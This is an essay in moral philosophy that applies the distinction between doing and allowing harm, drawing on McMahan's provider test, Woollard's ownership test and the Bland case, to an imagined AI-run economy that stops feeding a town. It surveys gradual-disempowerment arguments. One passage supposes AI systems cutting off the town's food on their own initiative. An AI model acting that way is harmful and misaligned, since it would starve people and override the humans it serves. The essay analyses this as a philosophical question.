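# Who counts as the provider when an AI-run economy stops supplying humans

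## The question and the example used throughout

In moral philosophy, a person does harm when their conduct is part of the process that brings the harm about, and allows harm when they could have prevented it but did not. Many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm. Withdrawing help is hard to classify as either. In 1993, the philosopher Jeff McMahan set out an influential view that someone who cuts off life-saving support may merely allow a death if they were providing that support, while a stranger who cuts it off kills.

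The question here is how that view applies to an AI-run economy, meaning one in which AI systems do nearly all the work and make most of the decisions about production. Suppose such an economy feeds and houses people and then stops. The provider could have been the AI systems, the companies that built or own them, or humanity at large, whose labour and writing went into building the economy. Stopping may count as doing harm or as allowing it, depending on which of these was the provider.

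### Doing harm and allowing it

The philosopher Fiona Woollard (2013) illustrates the difference with two cases in *If This Is My Body*. In both, a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital at once. In Non-Interpose, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who cannot get free. Bob could stop the boulder by driving his car into its path, but then he would not reach the hospital in time. He does not stop it, and it kills Victor. In Push, the boulder is stationary and blocks Bob's only route to the hospital. Bob pushes it, and it rolls down the slope and kills Victor.

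In both cases, Bob is trying to save his own life and Victor dies. Most people still think Bob is allowed to refuse to use his car as a shield but is not allowed to push the boulder.

Woollard explains this using Philippa Foot's idea that people pick out a particular sequence of events as the one that led to a death. The boulder's roll downhill belongs to that sequence. The absence of a wall in front of Victor also mattered, since a wall would have saved him, but it is only a background condition. On Woollard's account, an agent does harm if and only if some fact about the agent's behaviour is part of the sequence. If every relevant fact about the behaviour is a background condition, the agent merely allows the harm. Bob's push is part of the sequence, while his failure to move the car is a background condition, like the missing wall.

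This distinction is different from the one between moving and keeping still, as a case Woollard borrows from McMahan shows. A man has an illness that will disfigure him unless he has an expensive operation, and he grabs a wealthy stranger's wallet, which holds enough to pay for it. The stranger chases him and takes the wallet back. The stranger has acted, but has only allowed the disfigurement.

The classification determines how good a reason the agent needs. James Rachels, an early critic of the distinction between doing and allowing harm, imagined two men who want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing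 vs. Allowing Harm*, Warren Quinn replied that the distinction concerns what can justify an act, and that two unjustified acts may still be equally bad. He compared it with privacy rights. A householder's right to keep out the police gives way more easily than the right to keep out other citizens, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse.

If ending a food supply counted as allowing harm, that would not excuse it. Parents who do not feed their children only allow them to starve, and hardly anyone thinks this makes them less blameworthy. But weaker reasons, such as cost or a better use for the land, might then be enough to justify ending the supply.

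### Removing a barrier

A barrier is anything that keeps a harm from reaching someone, such as a safety net, a respirator or a supply of food. Removing a barrier is the hard case because it resembles both of Bob's cases. The agent acts, as in Push, but only lets through a danger that was already there, as in Non-Interpose.

Some removals seem to count as doing harm and others as allowing it. In an example of Woollard's, someone who takes away Fred's parachute before a jump does harm, even though they contribute only an absence. In an example of Jonathan Bennett's, a benefactor phones her lawyer to cancel a direct debit, and a starving child dies for lack of the money. She seems to have let the child die. Removals also occur in clear cases of killing. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that in many guns the trigger works by removing a barrier, and nobody thinks that shooting a person is allowing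 them to die.

By the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's count, philosophers have classified the removal of barriers to harm in four ways. Quinn and Bennett class every removal as doing harm. Samuel Rickless, following Foot, classes removals in general as allowing harm. On either view, who the provider was doesn't affect the classification. McMahan and Woollard think some removals do harm and others allow it. McMahan distinguishes them by who provided the barrier, and Woollard by whom it belongs to. The fourth view gives removals a category of their own. In Matthew Hanser's and Timothy Hall's versions, the morality of a removal still depends heavily on who has a claim to the thing removed. In Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland's version, an agent must give up more to avoid removing a barrier than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm.

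The provider question therefore matters most if the two uniform answers are wrong, and there is a fair case that they are. The first implies that cancelling the direct debit is a killing, and the second that taking Fred's parachute merely lets him fall. Rickless replies that the remover's malice distorts people's judgement in cases of this sort. That may be true of some of them, but it is hard to believe that a careless person who took the parachute for their own use, without malice, would merely have let Fred fall.

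### How the supply could stop

An AI-run economy could stop supplying people without anyone attacking them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that humans could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture through ordinary competition, without any coordinated bid for power by AI systems. They begin with why the economy serves people now. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, so firms do well by making what people want. Labour receives about 60% of income, so most people have something to spend. Both facts depend on firms needing workers. Once machines do the work better and more cheaply, firms that replace their workers outcompete firms that keep them, and can use their growing wealth to shift laws and opinion in favour of replacing workers.

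The economists Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, put the loss of that need into a formula. Production in their model takes physical capital, such as robots and computers, together with cognitive work $S$, which combines human work $H$ with the work of AI:

$$S = \left(\beta H^{\omega} + (1-\beta)\,AI^{\omega}\right)^{1/\omega}$$

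Here $\beta$ is the weight on human work and $\omega$ measures how well one kind of work can replace the other. When $\omega$ is below zero, $S$ falls to zero as $H$ does, so production without people is impossible. When $\omega$ is above zero, up to its maximum of one, $S$ stays positive even with $H$ at zero. The three economists also assume that AI grows faster than human work, so $H$ becomes a vanishing fraction of $S$ and labour's share of income falls towards zero. This does not by itself starve anyone, because payments to every citizen out of taxes on capital, or a share in the capital itself, could replace wages. Growiec and colleagues think these policies are the most likely to work. But the supply would then depend on somebody choosing to continue it, because producers would no longer need the people they fed.

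Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of economic power shrinks though they may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they cannot meet their basic needs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes something close to the relative kind, which it calls the "Hollow Economy", where measured activity booms while humans lose control.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, explained how the milder condition could turn into the worse one in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published in January 2026. He expects that goods and services will first become very cheap and people will enjoy their luxury apartments. The frightening phase comes later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that something basic runs short, perhaps land or power. People may then be priced out of the space and energy they need to live, because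 these would earn more in other uses and people's incomes do not keep pace. They may also lose out because others stop accepting their claim to what they have. Duvenaud imagines the government or the rest of the economy coming to see a family on its acre of land as "criminally decadent", since the same resources could run millions of virtual beings.

Tom Davidson is not convinced. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he argues that if wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than half and pass the money on. He expects power to concentrate among a few people, and doubts that all humans would lose it unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims people did not want them to have. He also asks for concrete examples of strong incentives to do things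 that harm people, such as "no longer making food".

On ownership, Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but still mostly missed out on the new wealth. He conceded that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would not go on collecting some small rent forever, which is a large concession because a small rent from an enormous economy could feed everyone. Davidson's forecast is not very reassuring either, at least for people who own nothing. A few rich humans could stop supplying a town as easily as a machine could, and the search for the provider would then start with them.

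In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit's scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse, and shows a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict and collective action to change the course of events. This seems right about a long decline, which leaves time to organise, but collective action would help less if the supply stopped within a week. The scenario had reached general news by October 2026, with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, but its likelihood is still disputed. We can address the provider question without settling that dispute, much as Woollard doesn't need statistics on boulders.

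### The town

The example is an invented town of 10,000 people. An automated network brings in 20 tonnes of food a day, or two kilograms per person. AI systems run the farms and drive the lorries. A developer built the models behind those systems and trained them on a large amount of human writing. Nobody in the town grows food any more, and no other supplier could step in quickly. One day the network's land and power go to other uses, the lorries stop coming, and the townspeople begin to go hungry. Nobody has poisoned the food or closed the road.

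In this example, hunger corresponds to the boulder and the daily delivery to the barrier. The comparison is imperfect because a barrier stays in place once someone has put it up, whereas food has to be delivered every morning. The deliveries therefore look like ongoing help, and stopping them looks like ceasing to help, which is usually a way of allowing harm. But this holds only if whoever stops the deliveries is the one who was providing the help.

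The AI systems are one candidate. They do all the daily work, from sowing to unloading, so they have by far the strongest claim if a provider is whoever does the work. The companies are a second candidate. The developer made the models, and the same firm or a different one may own the fields, the lorries and the power supply. Humanity is a third. People wrote what the models learned from, and generations of people bred the crops and built the roads and the grid. Humanity is an unusual provider because it includes the townspeople, so some of those who gave the help also receive it.

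Suppose the AI systems cut off the food on their own initiative. If they were the provider, they withdrew their own help and may only have allowed the hunger. If humanity was the provider, the systems removed a barrier that someone else had supplied, and they look much more like the person who stole Fred's parachute. McMahan and Woollard devised their tests for people with nets, cars and bank accounts, so all the verdicts on the town, including these, are inferences from their work.

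An economist could measure the town's loss without deciding who counts as the provider. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, inequality within a population is the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems take the gains that its members do not receive. But who takes those gains affects what could justify the stoppage and to whom the town should complain.

The town's size, food and dependence on the network stay the same in every case that follows. The cases differ only in who owns the farms and lorries, and in whether the decision to stop supplying the town comes from a company, a government or the AI systems themselves.

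## The doctor and the intruder at the respirator

A respirator is keeping a patient alive. In one version, the patient's enemy slips into the hospital and turns it off. In the other, a doctor turns it off with official approval. Both flip the same switch, and in both versions the patient dies of whatever had stopped their breathing. McMahan holds that the enemy does harm and that the doctor merely allows it. Woollard's overview *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* presents the pair as part of McMahan's argument against treating all removals of barriers alike.

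McMahan finds the difference between the doctor and the intruder in how each is related to the help that the switch cuts off. It can't lie in the movement of the hand or its effect on the patient, because those are the same in both cases.

### McMahan's test

In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993), McMahan looked for the criteria people use to distinguish killing from letting die. In a later book, *The Ethics of Killing*, he called whoever supplies life-supporting aid or protection the Provider, and whoever withdraws it the Remover. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu quote this passage in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005).

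According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, removing a barrier merely allows harm if and only if the remover provided the barrier and the barrier is either not self-sustaining or not yet operative. A barrier is self-sustaining if it needs nothing more from its provider, and operative once it is protecting someone. Being the provider is therefore necessary but not sufficient. A provider who removes a self-sustaining barrier that is already protecting someone does harm, just as a stranger would. The reasoning is that the protected person is already safe, whereas someone whose protection is still arriving, or has to be kept up, is still being helped.

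McMahan's Burning Building cases show how the conditions apply. Someone jumps from the top of a burning building, and a firefighter puts a self-standing net underneath and hurries off to other work. In one version, the jumper's enemy takes the net away. The enemy did not provide the net, so he does harm. In another, the firefighter moves the net to catch people at a second building. He did provide the net, but it stands up by itself, so it looks self-sustaining. He still counts as allowing harm, because the jumper has not reached the net yet. If it had already caught her and were holding her above the flames, he would seem to kill her by pulling it away.

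The respirator is different because it is already operating. A doctor who turns it off merely allows the death only if the machine is not self-sustaining, and a respirator can run for hours without anyone touching it. Persson and Savulescu report McMahan's answer that aid can be continuing even when nobody has to do anything more, provided the machine "draws continuously on the provider's resources and exacts opportunity costs from him".

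This answer preserves the verdict on the doctor, but it stretches the condition a long way. The firefighter's net also has other uses while it holds the jumper. If that alone made it continuing aid, he could pull it away at any time and count as merely letting her die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar difficulty with a case called Gallows. An innocent man stands on a trap door with a noose around his neck, and someone pulls the lever. If that person owns the trap door, his property has been holding the man up, and the test may imply that he merely allowed the hanging. That conclusion is implausible, so owning a barrier cannot always be enough to make it continuing aid.

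A person can count as the provider without having meant to help. In McMahan's case Impoverished Village, a woman has given her accountant full power of attorney and learns that, through a misunderstanding, he is about to give away a tenth of her income to save people in a remote village. She phones and stops him. She seems merely to allow the deaths, because the money was hers and had not yet reached anyone.

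Malice could be distorting people's judgement here too, so Woollard offers two cases with the same motive. A private citizen needs a net to save his wife, Violet, who is trapped in another burning building. In the first case he takes his own net from under a stranger, and in the second he takes the stranger's net. Woollard thinks he merely allows harm in the first case and does harm in the second, although the cases differ in who owns the net, which is her own test for distinguishing the two.

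She also describes an owner who removes his net because the heat might damage its expensive frame. She writes that many people would call this murder, but would not say the same if he had refused to put the net there in the first place. She thinks they are reacting to the fact that he acted, which she treats as separate from whether he did harm. A company that stops feeding a town because its land would earn more in another use is more like this owner than like the firefighter. Many people would probably call it a killer even if it passed McMahan's test.

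### Anthony Bland

An English court made the same distinction a few weeks after McMahan's article appeared. Anthony Bland was 17 when he was caught in the crush at the Hillsborough football ground on 15 April 1989. The crush cut off the oxygen to his brain and left him in a persistent vegetative state, unconscious and with no prospect of recovery. He could breathe unaided but could not swallow, and a tube through his nose carried food to his stomach. His doctors and parents came to think the feeding should stop. The hospital authority, the Airedale NHS Trust, asked the courts to declare that stopping would be lawful, and the case reached the House of Lords as *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993).

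Lord Goff, one of the judges, held that a doctor who stops life support is allowing the patient to die of an existing condition, just as if the treatment had never begun. An interloper who maliciously switches off the machine "may perform exactly the same act as the doctor", he said, but his conduct cannot count as an omission because he is interfering with treatment that the doctor is giving.

In *Criminal Law* (2020), Jonathan Herring asks whether it makes sense for the same behaviour to be an act when an interloper does it and an omission when a doctor does. He offers two defences. One is that the doctors connected the patient to the machine and then disconnected him, which returns him to the position he was in when he arrived, so their total contribution is nothing. The other is to treat the machine as ongoing support, so that switching it off is like stopping mouth-to-mouth resuscitation.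 This is very close to McMahan's idea of aid in progress. The first defence relies on the patient having been no better off before the doctors came, which is true of a man with crushed lungs but would not be true of a town that once grew its own food.

Lord Goff said that an omission like the doctor's is lawful only if it breaches no duty to the patient. Lord Keith, in the same House of Lords judgment, said that people who take responsibility for someone who cannot look after himself may not give it up unless somebody else takes over. If someone in charge of a baby fails to feed it and it dies as a result, that person is guilty of at least manslaughter. The doctors could stop treating Bland because, on the medical evidence, further treatment gave him no benefit. The people of the town benefit from their food every day, so *Bland* would give little support to a company that wished to stop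 supplying them, even if stopping were an omission.

The case also shows that the person who stops the treatment is often not the provider in any simple sense. The Trust brought the case, not the doctor, and a hospital usually owns the machine and pays for the power. The doctor can pass McMahan's test because someone may remove a barrier on its provider's behalf. The provider could even be the taxpayers who funded the Trust. A hospital therefore has the same kinds of candidate as the AI-run economy: those who do the work, the body that owns the equipment, and the public that paid for it. At a hospital this causes no trouble as long as they all agree, but if a doctor had stopped the feeding against the Trust's wishes, it would matter a great deal which of them was the provider.

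### Views on which the provider's identity does not settle the matter

Foot distinguished four ways a person can contribute to a harmful sequence of events: initiating it, sustaining it when it would otherwise have stopped, enabling it by removing an obstacle, and forbearing to prevent it. The first two count as doing harm and the last two as allowing it. As philosophers usually read her, turning off a respirator removes an obstacle to the illness, whoever does it. On this reading, both the enemy and the doctor merely allow the death, though the enemy may still have acted wickedly, as Jones did in Rachels's example.

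Rickless defends this view by imagining a well-meaning passer-by who moves the firefighter's net from under one person to save five. Rickless thinks the passer-by merely allows the one to die, just as the firefighter would have by moving it. The example has some force, because it is hard to see the passer-by as a killer. But McMahan may be able to explain it too. He thinks it would not matter if a second firefighter moved the net, because the two firefighters act as a team, though it is less clear that a passing stranger belongs to the team.

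Rickless treats Gallows differently. He says no threat existed before someone pulled the lever, so that person started the harmful sequence and did harm. This raises a difficulty for the town, where people are well fed until the lorries stop. The nearest case in the literature is one of Quinn's. A helpful man usually fires up his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out of fuel. One day he rushes off to save some friends, and the neighbour dies of cold. The man merely allowed the death, yet it seems odd to say the neighbour was already in danger. Rickless replies that a threat did exist, in the worsening weather and the neighbour's vulnerability to cold. By the same reasoning, people's need to eat is a threat that the deliveries hold back every day.

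But if hunger is always a background threat, then a thief who empties a starving family's cupboard merely allows them to starve, because he has only removed an obstacle to that threat. This is very hard to accept. Ben Bronner's *Two Ways to Kill a Patient* (2018) uses taking food from the starving as an obvious example of doing harm, and contrasts it with failing to give them any.

Quinn and Bennett go to the other extreme. In *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), Quinn argued that harmful action is harder to justify than harmful inaction. On his account, people do harm when their most direct contribution to the harm is an action, and flipping a switch is an action whether a doctor or an enemy does it. He suspected that withdrawals of aid might need "special amendments" to his account, but he never explained them, as Woollard notes.

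Bennett considers all the ways a person could have moved at the time. If most of them would not have led to the death, he counts the person's contribution as positive, which is roughly what others call doing harm. Few movements turn off a respirator, so this method also puts the doctor and the enemy in the same category. Bennett does not mean this as a criticism of the doctor, because he thinks the distinction between positive and negative contributions has no moral importance in itself.

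Bennett's method has a strange result when a competitor would have caused the same harm. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder imagines an assassin, Sassan, who shoots Victor while a second assassin stands ready to do it if Sassan hesitates. Most of the ways Sassan could have moved would still have left Victor dead, so Bennett's method implies that Sassan merely let him die, which is plainly false. Now suppose a company stops feeding the town, knowing that a rival would otherwise have bought the land and done the same. Most of what the company could have done would still have led to hunger, so by Bennett's method it merely allowed the hunger. Every firm under the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe could then use the same defence. Sassan's case is a good reason to reject that defence, because the second assassin doesn't make Sassan any less of a killer.

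### Persson and Savulescu's objection

Like McMahan, Persson and Savulescu want to define killing and letting die without moral judgements. They point out that earthquakes and predators kill, so killing cannot be a moral concept. A moral definition would also risk circularity, because people who called a death a killing because it was wrong could not then say it was wrong because it was a killing. McMahan agrees, and he and his critics think people make this mistake when they say that a mother who does not feed her baby has killed it. People say this because she had a duty to feed it.

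Persson and Savulescu think McMahan makes the opposite mistake. He counts aid as continuing when it uses "resources that properly belong to the Provider". They argue that what properly belongs to people is what they may rightfully use. If so, the owner of a respirator lets the patient die because he has a right to turn it off, while the enemy kills because he has no such right. Classifying an act as killing or letting die would then already involve a moral verdict, so the classification couldn't support that verdict.

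Their own account leaves ownership out. On their view, you let something happen only if it will happen unless something changes, you know you could change it, you decide not to, and it happens as a result. Things then turn out as they would have if you had made no decision. The mother's case fits, since the baby would also have died if she had been unconscious. The doctor's case does not, because the patient would have lived on if nobody had decided anything. So the doctor causes the death, as the enemy does, although Persson and Savulescu would say that the disease kills the patient. They draw the same conclusion about Bland. Removing his feeding tube caused his death, whereas not replacing an empty food bag would have let him die.

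Persson and Savulescu do not mean to condemn doctors. They think it absurd that someone might be forbidden to withdraw aid he was never obliged to give. They also reject the idea that killing is harder to justify than letting die, and they suspect that McMahan makes it look more plausible than it is by classifying permissible withdrawals of aid as "letting die".

Persson and Savulescu use fish to show how odd the role of ownership can be. McMahan accepts that a man who takes fish he has bred out of his aquarium lets them die, because he provided the water, while a man who takes fish out of the sea kills them. Suppose one fish from the sea has slipped into the aquarium. On McMahan's view, when the owner empties it, he kills that fish but lets the others die. A defender can answer that the owner had become the sea fish's provider too, because it was living in his water by then. But this answer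 still implies that he lets all the fish die, and hardly anyone would say that of a man who tips his goldfish onto the carpet.

McMahan's own example, Aborted Rescue, supports his view. A rescuer swims out to a drowning man, who panics and threatens to drown them both. The rescuer pushes him off, and he drowns. McMahan thinks it absurd that an attempt to help could turn the rescuer into a killer. Persson and Savulescu reply that it is not absurd if this killing is as permissible as leaving the man in the water would have been. The reply works for people who, like them, see no moral difference between killing and letting die. Anyone who sees a difference would have to conclude that starting a rescue exposes the rescuer to a more serious charge than staying on the beach, and that seems a good reason to prefer McMahan's answer.

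McMahan answered them in *On Harming and Killing* (2005). He admits that his account sometimes appeals to ownership but denies that this makes it depend on what is permissible, since people can own something and still be wrong to withdraw it from someone who needs it. He also returns to the stolen wallet. If you stop a poor man from stealing your wallet, which contains a million dollars, you only allow him to remain poor, because you denied him only your own help. If you stop him from stealing somebody else's, McMahan's account seems to imply that you make him poor. But preventing the theft is permissible in both cases, so if the account depended on permissibility, it would have classified both as allowing him to remain poor.

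This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but McMahan did change his mind about something else. Suppose a man who will die without a new kidney takes one of yours by force, lives with it for a considerable time, and dies when you take it back. McMahan writes that he would once have said you merely allowed the death, because you were withdrawing aid you had been giving against your will. He now thinks that you kill the thief, even though the kidney was always yours, because the thief had come to possess it so stably that your aid had become self-sustaining. McMahan contrasts this with a poor man whom you allow to live in your mansion and drive your limousine. If you withdraw these things, you only stop shielding him from his poverty, because he looked rich but never was independently of you, whereas a man who had stolen a fortune long ago would still be rich if you died.

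Bronner defends the usual view of the doctor differently, by separating two senses of "causing death". In one sense, people cause a death if their act makes the difference between life and death. In the other, they cause it only if they do harm rather than allow it. He thinks critics such as Persson and Savulescu show that the doctor causes death in the first sense, then treat this as if it showed that the doctor causes it in the second. His example is a doctor who properly writes an order not to resuscitate a patient. That act can make the difference between life and death, but nobody thinks the doctor has broken the rule against killing patients. Bronner also imagines a doctor stopping a gunshot victim's bleeding with her fingers. The victim, who is competent to decide, demands that she stop touching him, and she takes her fingers out. He dies because of what she did, but she has only stopped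 helping him.

These replies seem enough to save McMahan's verdict on the doctor, but ownership is still part of his test. That causes little trouble at a hospital, where everyone knows whose machine it is. In an AI-run economy, people might disagree about who owns the resources that feed the town. McMahan's test could not settle that dispute, because people must know the owner before they can apply it.

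McMahan also doubts how much the distinction between killing and letting die can matter morally. In the 1993 article, he considers a choice between killing one person to save two and allowing the two to die. He asks whether the way someone acts on a single occasion could really matter more than the whole extra life lost if two people die instead of one.

### Three ways to stop the town's food

To apply the test, suppose one company owns the town's farms, lorries and power supply, and the AI systems do what it tells them. The company could end the supply itself, like the doctor, or an intruder could break into its control system and end the supply, like the enemy. The verdicts below are inferences from the philosophers' accounts.

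In the mildest version, the company decides that no more lorries will leave the farms. Tomorrow's food has not reached anyone, so the supply is not operative in advance, and it needs another 20 tonnes every day, so it is not self-sustaining. If the company is the provider, it merely allows the hunger, whereas an intruder who cancels the same deliveries does harm.

On Quinn's account, and on Persson and Savulescu's, the answer could depend on how the company has set up its software. If the lorries leave every morning until someone cancels them, the company has to act to stop them, and so it does harm. If each week's deliveries need fresh approval and nobody gives it, the company only fails to act. Removing Bland's tube differs from not replacing an empty bag in the same way. It would be strange if a default setting decided whether a company had starved 10,000 people or let them starve. McMahan's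 test ignores the setting, which counts in its favour.

If the company orders the lorries back when they are already on the road, the food is like the net that has not yet caught the jumper, or the money the accountant was about to send. The company again merely allows the hunger, provided the food is still its own to withhold. That is doubtful if the townspeople have already paid for the food, and Woollard's question of whom it belongs to then becomes more useful than McMahan's question of who supplied it.

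Finally, suppose households keep three days' food, 60 tonnes across the town, and the company sends machines to collect it. The food already protects people and requires nothing more from the company, so the company does harm by taking it, even though it was the provider. This would probably be true even if the families had bought the food on credit and the company still legally owned it. The families possess the food as stably as the thief possessed the kidney, and it would still be in their cupboards if the company vanished overnight.

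| What happens | McMahan: the company does it | McMahan: an intruder does it | Foot (as usually read) and Rickless | Quinn and Bennett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries are never sent | Allows harm | Does harm | Allows harm | Does harm if stopping takes an action |
| Lorries turn back | Allows harm, if the food is still the company's | Does harm | Allows harm | Does harm |
| Food leaves people's kitchens | Does harm | Does harm | Allows harm | Does harm |

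Frozen food is a harder case because the company also supplies the electricity. Persson and Savulescu raised a similar problem about someone who leaves a heated shelter in a blizzard and dies of cold. McMahan replied that the shelter and the fire protect people differently, since the shelter stands by itself but someone has to keep feeding the fire. The food in a freezer is like the shelter, and the electricity is like the fire. A company that emptied the freezers would do harm, while one that cut off the power and let the food spoil would only allow it. The families would go equally hungry in both cases, so many of them would find the distinction hard to take seriously.

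The town also differs from the patient in how it came to need help. In 1993, McMahan limited his account to agents who had not caused the person's need for aid. According to Persson and Savulescu, he later allowed that even someone who has infected a patient merely lets him die by disconnecting him, although the earlier infection then turns out to have been a killing. If the company bought up the town's farms and closed them to make people rely on it, it is in something like the position of the person who infected the patient. Stopping the lorries might only allow harm, but closing the farms would have been part of how the company starved the town. The case is much less clear if the company sold food so cheaply that the local farmers gave up, because that could leave people just as dependent but is not like infecting them.

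## The parked car that stops a boulder

In Woollard's second pair of cases about Bob, he again has a snakebite and needs a hospital. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped, and a parked car in its path will stop it if the car stays there. Bob drives the car to the hospital, and the boulder kills Victor. The car is Bob's in Drive-Away (BC) and Victor's in Drive-Away (VC). Woollard holds that Bob merely allows harm when he leaves in his own car but does harm when he leaves in Victor's. Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, adds that Bob may save himself in his own car, even though Victor is using it as a shield, but may not take Victor's.

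### When an absence is part of the sequence

Woollard decides whether a fact about Bob's behaviour is part of the sequence leading to Victor's death or only a background condition by asking whether it is substantial, meaning suited by nature to be a link in a sequence. Most substantial facts are positive facts, which are about what is the case, such as that a boulder is rolling. Negative facts, which are about what is not the case, are normally background conditions. Bennett's work gives her one way to tell them apart. "The car is in the boulder's path" is positive because it confines the car to a small strip of hillside, while "The car is not in the boulder's path" is negative because it allows the car to be almost anywhere else.

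Bob's driving the car made a difference to Victor only because it left a gap where the car had been. If the boulder had been too big for the car to stop, neither the gap nor the driving would have made a difference. Woollard says the driving is relevant solely through the gap. When the car is Bob's, the gap is a background condition, and whatever matters solely through a background condition is itself only a background condition. So in this case the driving is not part of the sequence, even though it is a positive fact that made a difference to Victor, and Bob merely allows the death.

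Woollard classifies the gap differently when the car is Victor's, even though it looks the same. She calls the absence of a victim's own barrier "relatively substantial", meaning that it is a link in the sequence leading to that victim's harm, though not in every sequence it affects. If plants later grow where Victor's car used to block the sun, its absence is only a background condition of their growth. She treats Victor's death differently because he has lost protection he had provided for himself. In the 2019 paper, she adds that we assume by default that others will leave alone the property we are using.

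Guns seem to be a counterexample, because pulling the trigger removes a barrier that belongs to the killer. Woollard answers that this barrier, a catch, also keeps the gun's spring under pressure, which makes it part of the threat. She amends her account so that the absence of an agent's own resource can be a link in the sequence when the resource helps produce the harm.

In *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of the book in which Woollard developed the account, Blair (2015) explains that other absences can count too. If someone sucks the oxygen out of a room and the person inside dies, the lack of oxygen is substantial because it goes against "normal presuppositions", the things people take for granted. Blair objects that nobody would be surprised by a lack of oxygen in a war zone where bombs have removed it from the air for years. The account would then imply that the bomber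 merely allows people to suffocate, which is plainly wrong.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Doing and Allowing Harm* describes a case with the same lesson. An astronaut named Paul has run out of oxygen and is trapped in a cave on Mars that happens to contain a pocket of breathable air. His enemy Peter, the only person who knows about the air, pumps it out. Peter clearly does harm, even though nobody expects to find air on Mars.

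Woollard has a better answer to both cases than an appeal to expectations. In a footnote to the 2013 article, Woollard counts an unclaimed natural resource as the victim's if the victim is obviously using it. Paul and the people in the war zone are breathing the air, so it is temporarily theirs.

### Why it matters whose barrier it is

Woollard's argument that the distinction matters starts from an observation by Frances Kamm. A driver might swerve into a tree to avoid hitting a pedestrian, or might hit the tree to save one. In the first case, the driver avoids intruding on the pedestrian, an intrusion Woollard calls causal imposition. In the second, the driver faces a demand because the pedestrian needs help, an intrusion on the driver that Woollard calls normative imposition.

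She argues that my car is not really mine if other people may take it whenever they need it, or if I must give it up whenever someone else needs it more. On her view, nothing can belong to a person without some protection against both. A constraint against doing harm protects against the first, and permission to allow harm protects against the second. Neither requires other people to look after what is mine. If I get soaked in a rainstorm beside someone with a spare umbrella, that person has not infringed my authority over my body.

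Quinn had already argued that without a constraint against doing harm, a person's body would be common property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard-Snyder replied that any strong set of rights might prevent this, even one that ranked rights over the upper half of the body above rights over the lower half. Woollard answers this objection by considering a rule that forbids allowing harm as strictly as doing it. Everyone would then have to use their own body to protect other people's, so nobody would have their own body at their disposal.

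In Woollard's sense, a thing belongs to someone if it is theirs to use because of some relationship other than needing it. This requires less than legal ownership. A rented car belongs to Bob for the day, though he may not sell it. Woollard openly makes the distinction between doing and allowing harm depend on a moral question, which is what Persson and Savulescu accused McMahan of doing. She thinks this is appropriate, because nobody can tell whether Bob has intruded on Victor without knowing what is Victor's. Her account is not circular as long as people can settle what belongs to whom without first deciding who did harm.

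Her argument is more convincing about bodies than about cars. She treats the body as the clearest case of something that belongs to a person, and accepts that other belongings have weaker protection. Hall, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that ordinary constraints against harming people come from personal rights that exist before any political arrangement, but that constraints against denying them resources do not. People don't need property law to know that Bob may not push a boulder onto Victor, but they need some property rules to know whose car it is. In an AI-run economy, whoever could change those rules could also change who counts as doing harm, unless people have moral claims to things beyond their legal ones.

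### Supplying a barrier and owning it

Woollard argues that McMahan's question of who supplied a barrier depends on her own question of whose it is. The woman in Impoverished Village did nothing to set up the gift, so she can be the provider only because the money was hers.

In Woollard's next version of the case, the woman's money sits in an account that pays its interest to the village each month, and the villagers have fed themselves on it for more than a year. The aid is already operative and needs nothing more from her, so McMahan's conditions seem to imply that she does harm by withdrawing the money. Woollard thinks she still merely allows the harm, though she may owe the villagers notice. McMahan could agree, since he said of the respirator that aid continues while it draws on the provider's resources, but his test would then depend mainly on who owns the resources.

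The tests are easier to compare if one person can supply the barrier while another owns it. Suppose someone parks a car in the boulder's path to protect Victor, and Bob drives it away before the boulder arrives. Either Bob or a passing hiker parked the car, and either Bob or Victor owns it. In the table, "supplying" the car means putting it in place.

| Who parked the car | Whose car it is | Verdict by who supplied it | Verdict by whose it is |
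|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Bob's | Allows harm | Allows harm |
| Bob | Victor's | Allows harm | Does harm |
| The hiker | Bob's | Does harm | Allows harm |
| The hiker | Victor's | Does harm | Does harm |

If Bob removes his own car after parking it in the boulder's path, he withdraws help that has not yet taken effect and takes away only something of his. If the hiker parked Victor's car there, Bob had no part in the help, and by removing the car he takes away Victor's own protection. McMahan and Woollard agree about both cases.

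They seem to disagree when the hiker has borrowed Bob's car without asking. Bob didn't literally supply the barrier, so by the supply test he does harm by driving away. That is hard to believe, because a stranger could then turn Bob into a killer by moving his car. McMahan would probably reject it too, because the case has the same structure as Impoverished Village, with the hiker in place of the accountant, where he treats the owner of the money as the provider.

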